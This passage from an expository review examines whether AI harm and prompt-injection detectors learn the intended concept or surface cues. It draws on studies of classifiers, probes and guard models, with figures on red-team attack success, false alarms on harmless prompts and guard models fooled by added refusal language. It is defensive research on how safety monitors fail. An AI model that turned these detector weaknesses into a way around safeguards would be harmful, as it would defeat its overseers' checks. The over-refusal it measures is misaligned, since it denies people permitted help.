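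The real classifier is better than that, since it let through about three quarters of the GPQA questions. Its errors may still come partly from treating technical language as a sign of danger. The harmless list mostly describes everyday and school chemistry, which would explain why the classifier flagged so few of the easier MMLU questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to limited ability instead. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms on both sets of questions at the same level of robustness. The two explanations are compatible, because a more capable model may rely less on vocabulary.

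### The 2026 successor and its use of a probe

The original classifiers could miss a harmful exchange if neither the request nor the response looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that judges the response together with the request. To save compute, the paper also added a less compute-intensive first stage that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

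In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model, which the model computes anyway. For each word piece t, the probe multiplies the activations a by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

score at t = w · a + b

The probe averages its scores over neighbouring word pieces, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Training therefore gives the most weight to the places where the probe's score is highest, which allows the probe to treat a harmless opening as harmless. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the language model's.

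The researchers compared four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
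| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% figure with the 0.38% figure from 2025, but their version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. The 0.05% and 0.38% figures also concern different lists of harmful content.

The evidence for greater robustness is suggestive. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, the expected number would be 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and some of the target questions had also changed. The gain in efficiency is clearer, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the computing power of the older design.

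The probe shows why the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is not enough to judge whether a classifier has learned the concept. The researchers set the probe and two fine-tuned classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Like the horse probe that worked without horses, it may partly detect what usually accompanies the concept, in this case scientific content. Its errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' errors did with each other, which is why combining the probe with the larger classifier helped. Cunningham and colleagues leave it to future work to create training examples that teach the intended boundary more precisely.

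### Moving the boundary by rewriting the lists

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how much the false alarms depend on the written categories. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the safeguards initially blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic accepted the false alarms because it had found in tests that Fable 5 could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

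In August, the company revised the lists with advice from experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the new lists describe harmless uses in detail and that the company retrained the classifier on data based on them. Blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity questions.

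The 85% figure measures how often the classifier triggers, not its accuracy. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally responds to harmful content, but one cannot tell from a count of blocks which earlier blocks were mistakes or whether the classifier now misses harmful content it used to catch. It is also unclear how many of the original false alarms were failures of learning. At launch, Anthropic deliberately restricted nearly all of biology, so a classifier that blocked a question about blood test results may have learned exactly what its designers asked for. The new lists still restrict research with both peaceful and military uses, including work in virology and toxicology. If the classifier blocks a harmless virologist, one has to check the lists to know whether it misunderstood the concept or applied it correctly.

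## Testing harm detectors with altered content and unseen datasets

Once designers have written down what counts as harmful, researchers can test whether a detector responds to harm or to the words and sentence forms that usually accompany it. They change a text's content and wording separately, or test the detector on texts from a source that was not in its training data.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair tests whether a detector notices a small edit that changes whether a question is harmful. "How do I kill the process?" and "How do I kill the postman?" differ by one word, and a detector that has learned the concept should flag only the second. A detector that fails this test is too invariant to changes in meaning. The converse test keeps the harm and changes the wording. The detector should also flag "How could I make sure the postman never wakes up?", which is much the same request.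 If it doesn't, it is too sensitive to wording. Both tests are necessary because a detector that flags everything passes every rewording test.

A standard test can miss either failure if harm and alarming wording nearly always occur together. The counts here are invented:

| | Alarming wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 480 | 20 |
| Harmless | 20 | 480 |

A detector that responds only to alarming wording classifies 960 of these 1,000 texts correctly (96%). On 100 matched pairs in which both texts have alarming wording, it flags all 200 texts, so it gets exactly one text right in each pair. If someone restates 100 harmful requests in neutral words, it misses all of them.

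Which texts are tested matters more than whether they are scored in pairs. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on pairs of edited film reviews and on pairs of hateful or harmless statements. The share of pairs with two right answers was always within 0.008 of the product of the accuracies on the two halves of the pairs. The same holds in the invented example, where 100% on the harmful texts times 0% on the harmless ones gives 0%. Accuracy on harmless texts with alarming wording would therefore have revealed the problem without pairing, provided the test included enough of these texts and their results were reported separately.

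### Probes that respond to the form of a sentence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran tests of this kind on probes that detect harmful prompts. Each probe read a language model's activations at the prompt's last token. The researchers trained it on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary prompts, then tested it on other prompts from the same two collections. Accuracy was over 98% for every combination.

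Such a test is easy to pass. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, mostly above 95%.

The probes did much worse on collections they had not seen. Across seven language models, they still recognised 79% to 95% of a new set of harmless prompts. But they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and 43% of those in AdvBench, and some caught almost none. Probes on larger language models were no better.

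To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence form and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful (8% to 37% accuracy). When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites into a different sentence form, the probes flagged 0% to 17% of them (83% to 100% accuracy).

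For one of the language models, Llama-3.1-8B, the results on AdvBench fill all four combinations of content and form:

| | Form of the harmful training prompts | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all flagged | 15% or 42% flagged, depending on the training data |
| Harmless content | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

Changing the form of the prompts moved the share that the probes flagged by roughly 60 to 85 percentage points, while changing the content moved it by 10 to 40.

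The comparison has some limitations. The figures for harmful content in another form come from probes with different training data, and the datasets differ in topic as well as form. Some of the harmless rewrites may also be strange, since the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". The researchers paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. If GPT-4o's paraphrases of the harmful originals had also passed as harmless, that would have shown more directly that the probes depended on form.

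Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the safe prompts from XSTest, which are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Using an earlier layer or a more complex classifier did not solve the generalisation problem.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A probe trained on a single collection of harmful examples will almost inevitably learn that collection's style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email.

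Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt.

A probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with a random split, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. When Fomin instead trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, the AUC was 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUCs of probes on three other language models fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

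The average combines very different results. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, although both datasets consist of harmful requests.

One reason for the drop is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This cannot explain the whole drop, because on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy still fell by 12.5 points when the dataset was left out of training.

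Part of the drop may also be due to how broad the category is. A request for a bomb recipe and a hidden instruction to forward someone's email have little in common except that a security team wants to stop both. A detector that has learned one concept perfectly could still fail on the other.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also examined individual features, which came from a sparse autoencoder. The probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ, and coefficient retention measures how far that weight depends on any single dataset:

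rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ(without dataset i) / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets. Its weight is 1.8 without the office emails, 2.1 without the password attacks, and 0.3 without the role-play jailbreaks. Dividing each by the full weight gives 0.9, 1.05 and 0.15, and the feature's retention is the smallest of these, 0.15. The feature seemed useful almost entirely because of the role-play jailbreaks. A negative retention means the weight changed sign when one dataset was missing.

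Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% fell below this cutoff for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would lower the share to 14%, and a cutoff of 0.7 would raise it to 56%.

Retention measures how much a feature depends on a particular dataset rather than its relevance to the concept, so low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. Nearly all the password attacks come from one dataset, which accounts for more of Llama's shortcuts than any other. A feature that responds to requests for a password belongs to the concept, yet it could lose most of its weight when that dataset is missing. High retention does not prove relevance either, since a feature that responds to violent vocabulary could keep its weight if such vocabulary marks malicious prompts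 in every dataset.

These features also do not explain the drop in performance. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed the AUC by only about 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

One remedy that Fomin tried without success was "adversarial training", which in that paper means training the network against a second classifier, not on altered or attacking inputs. The second classifier tries to identify the source dataset from the network's internal representation, and the network learns a representation that makes this difficult. This improved overall accuracy on the left-out datasets by only 0.4 points. Fomin notes that leaving out datasets tests for distribution shift, not for robustness to attackers.

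### What a failing probe shows about the language model

None of the probes in these two studies were trained for adversarial robustness, so this does not show that robust detectors fail in the same way. The failures do show that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate on familiar data while relying heavily on the wrong cues.

A badly trained probe also doesn't show that the underlying language model lacks the concept. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes had evidently failed to use information the models had. But harm and alarming wording tend to occur together in these standard datasets. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test of whether they understood harm.

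Better training data helps a probe, but only to a point. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes on up to 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts sounded harmful. They then tested the probes on 2,248 prompts reworded to suggest the wrong label. Some were harmful requests in persuasive or technical language, and others were harmless instructions with one or two violent-sounding words. A third group mixed harmful and harmless requests, all placed inside the elaborate stories that jailbreaks often use.

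They compared the probes with three classifiers that see only the text (one using word frequencies and two using sentence embeddings) and with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. On familiar data, every method had an AUC of at least 0.96. On the reworded prompts, the medians across 15 language models were:

| Detector | AUC on reworded prompts |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, which compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts | 0.65 |
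| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier using a general-purpose sentence embedding | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 |

All the detectors except Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same prompts, and the probes in the table read the activations at the end of the user's instruction. The linear probe did better than word frequencies, so the near-tie that Wang and colleagues found does not hold for every probe and test. But it was hardly better than the sentence embedding, which uses nothing from the language model under test.

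The jailbreak-style prompts are the closest to matched pairs, because similar stories surround harmful and harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues added the share of harmful requests a detector missed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. Random guessing gives a total of 1. Latent Guard, at its published threshold, scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on all 15 models, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50. Llama Guard 3 had therefore learned something about harm that still applies when a story surrounds the request, though it made many mistakes.

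Training the linear probe on harmless prompts that sound alarming made it much better at telling such prompts from harmful ones, but mostly shifted its false alarms to other kinds of prompts. At a threshold suited to the alarming-sounding prompts, it flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside jailbreak-style stories, whereas the language models themselves refused only 4%. The probe had apparently learned that alarming wording can be harmless, but had not learned to ignore surface features in general.

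### Functional test suites

A functional test suite is a collection of small tests, each covering one kind of case that a detector should handle. The best-known one for hate speech is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Its 29 tests, chosen after interviews with people from civil society organisations, contain 3,728 short texts. Some tests contain hateful statements, such as implied insults or insults with altered spelling. Others contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Separate results for each kind of case show differences in performance that an average would hide.

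*Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that the best of the four detectors Röttger and colleagues tested was Perspective, a commercial one, which labelled 90% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three language models still misclassified 77% to 94% of texts that quote hate to condemn it.

Current models do much better. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had average accuracies of 95% to 97%, with hateful and harmless texts weighted equally. Their lowest accuracy on quoted hate was 84%. Accuracy can vary far more in other languages. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which adapts the suite to Southeast Asian languages, the accuracy of 12 models on implied insults in one language ranged from 29% to 94%.

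Some models fail systematically despite high scores in English. HateCheck contains 421 sentence templates filled in for seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Swapping the group should never change the label. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

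Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's extra misses for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 evidently used the definition, but inconsistently.

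A failed test can also mean that a detector has learned a different concept from the one the suite's makers intended. All four models got the same 26 texts wrong, about ten times as many as one would expect if their errors were independent. Most of these were abuse that targets no protected group, such as "You are human garbage," which HateCheck labels as not hateful. Like blocking the virologist, these results are errors only under a particular written definition.

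### Harmless text with alarming words

The usual functional test for guard models is XSTest, and results vary widely. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40% to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a small classifier outperformed Llama Guard 2 and 3, so size alone does not determine how well a detector handles alarming words.

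As with Anthropic's classifiers, a low false positive rate on ordinary text does not guarantee a low rate on harder cases. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences under which a language model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

False alarms can also increase with the number of suspicious words. NotInject is a collection of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore". According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Only ShieldGemma and the paper's own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts.

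To show that the words themselves cause the false alarms, one has to remove them and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* with five filters for prompt injections. All the prompts were harmless, so every figure is a false positive rate:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts without the trigger words |
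|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

LakeraGuard scores 49 points lower on prompts containing trigger words than on ordinary prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts recovers only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else about those prompts. For ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 points of a 40-point gap. Comparing unmatched sets of prompts can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a single cue.

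Li and colleagues also tested language models that developers had fine-tuned on examples of prompt injections. One fine-tuning method, StruQ, raised a Llama model's refusal rate on prompts with trigger words from 7% to 12%. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that StruQ models refused about 70% of its 61 harmless texts, one of which was documentation that began "To ignore whitespace differences". Models trained with another method, SecAlign, refused 3% to 7% of texts with trigger words on general subjects but 45% to 65% of those about computer security, even though the developers had included harmless security documents in the training data to prevent such refusals. All these models were trained on attacks, but not on attacks adapted to defeat them.

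### The same suites on adversarially trained detectors

Few researchers have run functional test suites on harm detectors that were adversarially trained in the strict sense. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) is an early example. Over several rounds, people wrote texts to fool a hate-speech detector, and the researchers retrained it on those texts. The first version was 60% accurate on HateCheck, one such suite, while the fourth correctly classified 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones.

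The improvement was uneven. The second version classified 91% of the hateful texts correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first version. A round of adversarial training can apparently make a detector more likely to label texts as hateful before later rounds teach it to distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones.

The final scores also overstate what the detector learned, because some of the training material exploited the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The paper warns that the suite is therefore not fully independent. It also warns that the suite has only negative predictive power, meaning that it can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that a detector has none.

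*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model trained against an attacking program. The program disguises prompts until the guard model mislabels them, and the guard model then trains on the disguised versions. The program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone is not a sign of harm. The resulting guard model caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine collections, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the model it started from.

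The guard model also correctly passed 97.6% of the safe XSTest prompts and 80.0% of JBB-Benign, a set of harmless prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones, all of which it flagged. It outperformed Qwen3Guard on both harmless sets. JBB-Benign seems to be the harder test. The XSTest result is less impressive than it looks because the harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, which, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

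Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the harmless training data and measured how many harmless prompts still passed. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks:

| Harmless prompts in training | PIQA passed | JBB-Benign passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Plain only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full version, so a test using only harmful prompts would have made them look like improvements.

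## Identifying and removing the cues a text classifier relies on

A functional test suite checks only for cues that its makers thought of. Searching the training data for patterns that predict the label can reveal others, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the trained classifier relies on them.

### Why a correlation does not show use

MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In a balanced sample of the training data, the second sentence has a negation word such as "not" or "never" in 32% of the contradictions but about 14% of the other pairs. Negation alone does not make two sentences contradict each other, since "The shop is open" and "The shop is not closed" agree.

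A classifier trained on MNLI might treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Or it might compare the meanings of the sentences without using negation as a cue. Its answers would still correlate with negation, because the correct labels do.

Pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer are more informative. A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when a negation is present. But sentences with negations may also be harder or differ in other ways. As with the trigger words in prompts, the direct test is to remove the cue without changing the correct answer and see whether the classifier's output changes.

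### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this process. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, neither of which was adversarially trained. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rule against examples, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary.
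2. A program applies the rules to labelled examples. It keeps a rule only if the pattern is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it, must be at least 1.5 both times.
3. The classifier then labels texts in which the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. The rule survives if the classifier gives that label more often here than on texts without the pattern.
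4. GPT-4o edits texts as little as possible so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. Swapping in a synonym that the rule happens not to list is forbidden. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without knowing the original label, and GPT-4o tries again if the two labels differ.
5. For each text, the researchers subtract the classifier's original probability for the associated label from its probability after the edit. They conclude that the classifier uses the cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

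For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty rules left 172, from which the second step selected the ten highest-scoring ones.

### An example of the paired test

Suppose the first sentence is "The shop opens every morning at nine" and the second is "The shop does not open in the morning". An edit could change the second to "The shop opens only in the evening". The sentences still contradict each other, so a classifier that understands them has little reason to become less confident. The table gives invented probabilities of "contradiction" for five such pairs:

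| Pair | Classifier A, before and after | Change | Classifier B, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90, 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.70, 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.95, 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.85, 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.90, 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.90, 0.85 | −0.05 |

The average change is −0.10 for both classifiers. The t-test compares this average with how much the changes vary:

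t = average change / (standard deviation of the changes / √number of pairs)

For classifier A, the standard deviation is 0.035, so t is −6.3 and p is about 0.003. Classifier A passes the test, so it counts as using negation. For classifier B, the standard deviation is 0.29, t is −0.77 and p is about 0.49. Nearly all of B's average comes from one pair and could easily be due to chance. A test with more pairs might find an effect, so this result does not prove that B ignores negation.

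### Results on sentence pairs

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten MNLI cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. These are five of the ten:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
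| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, yet RoBERTa hardly responded to three of the cues that BERT used. The correlations in a dataset therefore do not determine which shortcuts a classifier learns.

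The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that neither model uses it. The evidence for that is weak, because only 27 edited pairs were available and BERT's average change was nearly as large as it was for negation, which had 421 pairs in one of the runs.

The researchers then used the confirmed cues to retrain the classifiers. The most successful method trains the classifier together with a simple model that sees only the cues, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. They tested classifiers trained this way on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share many words and guessing gives 50% accuracy. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

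After the retraining, BERT had still not learned when one sentence implies another. HANS includes pairs in which the second sentence is a fragment of the first but does not follow from it, such as "The lawyer near the judge smiled" and "The judge smiled". BERT's accuracy on these pairs rose from 1.4% to only 19.3%. The researchers repeated the edit test on four other versions of the retraining and found that the average effect of removing the cues had fallen by 52% to 62%, so the shortcuts were weaker but not eliminated.

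### Toxic comments and film reviews

The second task was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, which has about 269,000 training comments. Its test measures accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, such as Muslim or Black, for 16 groups in total. A BERT model with ordinary training correctly classified 92.6% of all comments, but only 59.0% in the group where it was least accurate.

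UNMASK selected ten cues, and both BERT and RoBERTa used all of them. Six of the cues contained words for the identities, although GPT-4o had not seen the identity labels. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the training comments into groups by cue and label, made the groups equal in size, and retrained only each model's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% for BERT, and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier version of this method reached 70.1% in 2023, but people had to label the groups by hand.

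Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, even though the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic. But insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so this cue may not be spurious. The test shows that a classifier uses a cue, but people have to judge whether the cue belongs to the concept. The edits also often removed several cues at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single cue.

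On film reviews, UNMASK found no cue that BERT used. It had selected lists of words, such as "excellent" and "worst", that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. Five lists for one dataset and eight for another appeared in enough reviews to test. Removing the words changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, and none of the changes was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words of praise and criticism express what the task measures.

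BERT may still use such words despite this result, because a positive review has to stay positive after the edit and so still contains other praise. When the researchers instead erased the directions in BERT's activations that corresponded to the cues, accuracy on one of the datasets fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. BERT apparently relies on sentiment words in general rather than on any one list.

UNMASK can also miss shortcuts altogether, since many cues of topic or style are hard to write as a simple rule.

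### Guard models that trust refusals

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guard models treat refusal language as a sign that a response is harmless, even when the response also contains harmful content.

The likely cause is the training data. Developers often use a safety-trained language model to write the harmless responses and a model without such training to write the harmful ones. The safety-trained model tends to refuse harmful prompts, so almost all refusals end up among the harmless examples. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful".

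Two guard models trained on more varied harmless responses hardly relied on the shortcut. This supports the explanation, but those models also differed from the rest in other ways. Retraining the same model with and without harmful responses that contain refusals would be a more direct test.

To repair the guard models, Feng and colleagues left the weights unchanged and learned which neurons and attention heads to switch off. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The researchers searched for a way to split these components into one set that reproduced the guard model's normal answers, which would stay on, and another that reproduced the mistakes caused by refusal language, which would be switched off. A penalty kept the second set small, at 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

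The failure rate is the share of harmful responses that a guard model detects at first but misses once refusal language is added. The repair lowered the mean rate across seven guard models from 16.39% to 3.44%, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on a dataset not used in the repair. Five of the models also report whether a response is a refusal. They recognised 96.9% of refusals after the repair, compared with 98.9% before. Recognising a refusal and mistaking it for a sign of harmlessness therefore seem to depend on partly different components.

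Removing the shortcut without weakening harm detection was harder. In one guard model, switching off only neurons eliminated the failures but also reduced the share of harmful responses it detected from 67% to 30%. Switching off a jointly chosen set of neurons and attention heads avoided this drop.

The repair may also have made the guard models quicker to flag responses in general. On the main test set, they detected 76.7% of ordinary harmful responses after the repair, up from 71.6%. But their mean F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses they catch with the share of flagged responses that are harmful, stayed at about 75%, so a larger share of the responses they flagged must have been harmless. By a rough calculation from the averages, the share of flagged responses that were harmful fell from 79% to 73%.

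A guard model that flags more of everything will also miss fewer harmful responses when refusal language is added, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the shortcut. The researchers added neutral sentences as a control before the repair, and repeating that control afterwards would have helped separate the two effects. The unchanged F1 score also suggests that the repaired models were no better overall at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The repair reduced the influence of one misleading cue, which is useful for security but is not evidence that the models had learned what harm is.

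### Training on matched pairs

Developers can build training data in which the usual cues do not predict the label, instead of removing cues one at a time. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two guard models for user prompts, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, that Astroware AI built with the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India. Like Anthropic's classifiers, the models learn from examples based on written lists of harmful and harmless content.

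Astroware's lists have 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, the developers describe a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. The counterpart of a request for help with arson, for example, might be a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. A language model writes the two prompts together so that they also share a style. As in the training of DARWIN, the developers disguise both kinds of prompt, for example with role-play or computer code.

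They also keep both members of a pair, and all their translations, in the same split of the data. Otherwise a model could be trained on the harmful prompt and tested on its harmless counterpart, and the score would partly reflect how it handles a topic it was trained on. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

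Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model averaged an F1 score of 90.9% and the larger one 92.1%. The best of the other guard models tested, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0%. But Astroware had based its own prompts on training material from the makers of four of these benchmarks. On the other three, the smaller model's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen came entirely from one of them.

The false positive rate depended strongly on the test. The smaller model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on the seven benchmarks, but 22.1% of the English ones in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual collection. For Indic languages, it flagged 68.5%, and the larger model did only slightly better, at 60.7%. The larger model missed few harmful prompts in these languages, so its main weakness was flagging harmless ones, which the harmless counterparts should have prevented.

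Astroware argues that many of the remaining errors on the seven benchmarks are mistakes in the labels. It re-examined 1,420 errors using its own definitions and judged 51.5% of them to be mislabelled. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Some of these labels do look wrong, but the review covered only cases where the model disagreed with the benchmark. If both were wrong in the same way, the review would have missed the mistake, so the corrected scores are probably too favourable.

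The main results lack two controls. The first is a version of the model trained on the same amount of data without the matched pairs, which would show how much the pairs helped. The second is accuracy on pairs the model had not seen, reported separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Astroware's data split makes the second test possible, and high accuracy on it would be the most direct evidence that the model had learned to judge intent.

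Matched pairs can also introduce new cues. The harmless counterparts always have one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, law or journalism. A model could learn to classify prompts that sound scholarly as harmless, much as other guard models learned to do with refusals. Astroware also adds educational pretexts to harmful prompts, which should weaken this cue. Only a test with new framings could show whether it worked.

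### What internal evidence adds

All these tests compare a classifier's outputs. Looking inside a language model can show whether it has information about harm that its outputs do not reflect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Llama and Qwen models trained to refuse harmful requests.

One study compared a model's activations at two points: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the full prompt, which includes formatting added after the instruction. Harmful instructions had similar activations at the first point whether or not the model went on to refuse them, but at the second point the activations depended mainly on whether it would refuse. The study subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones at the first point to get a harmfulness direction. It also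 obtained a separate refusal direction.

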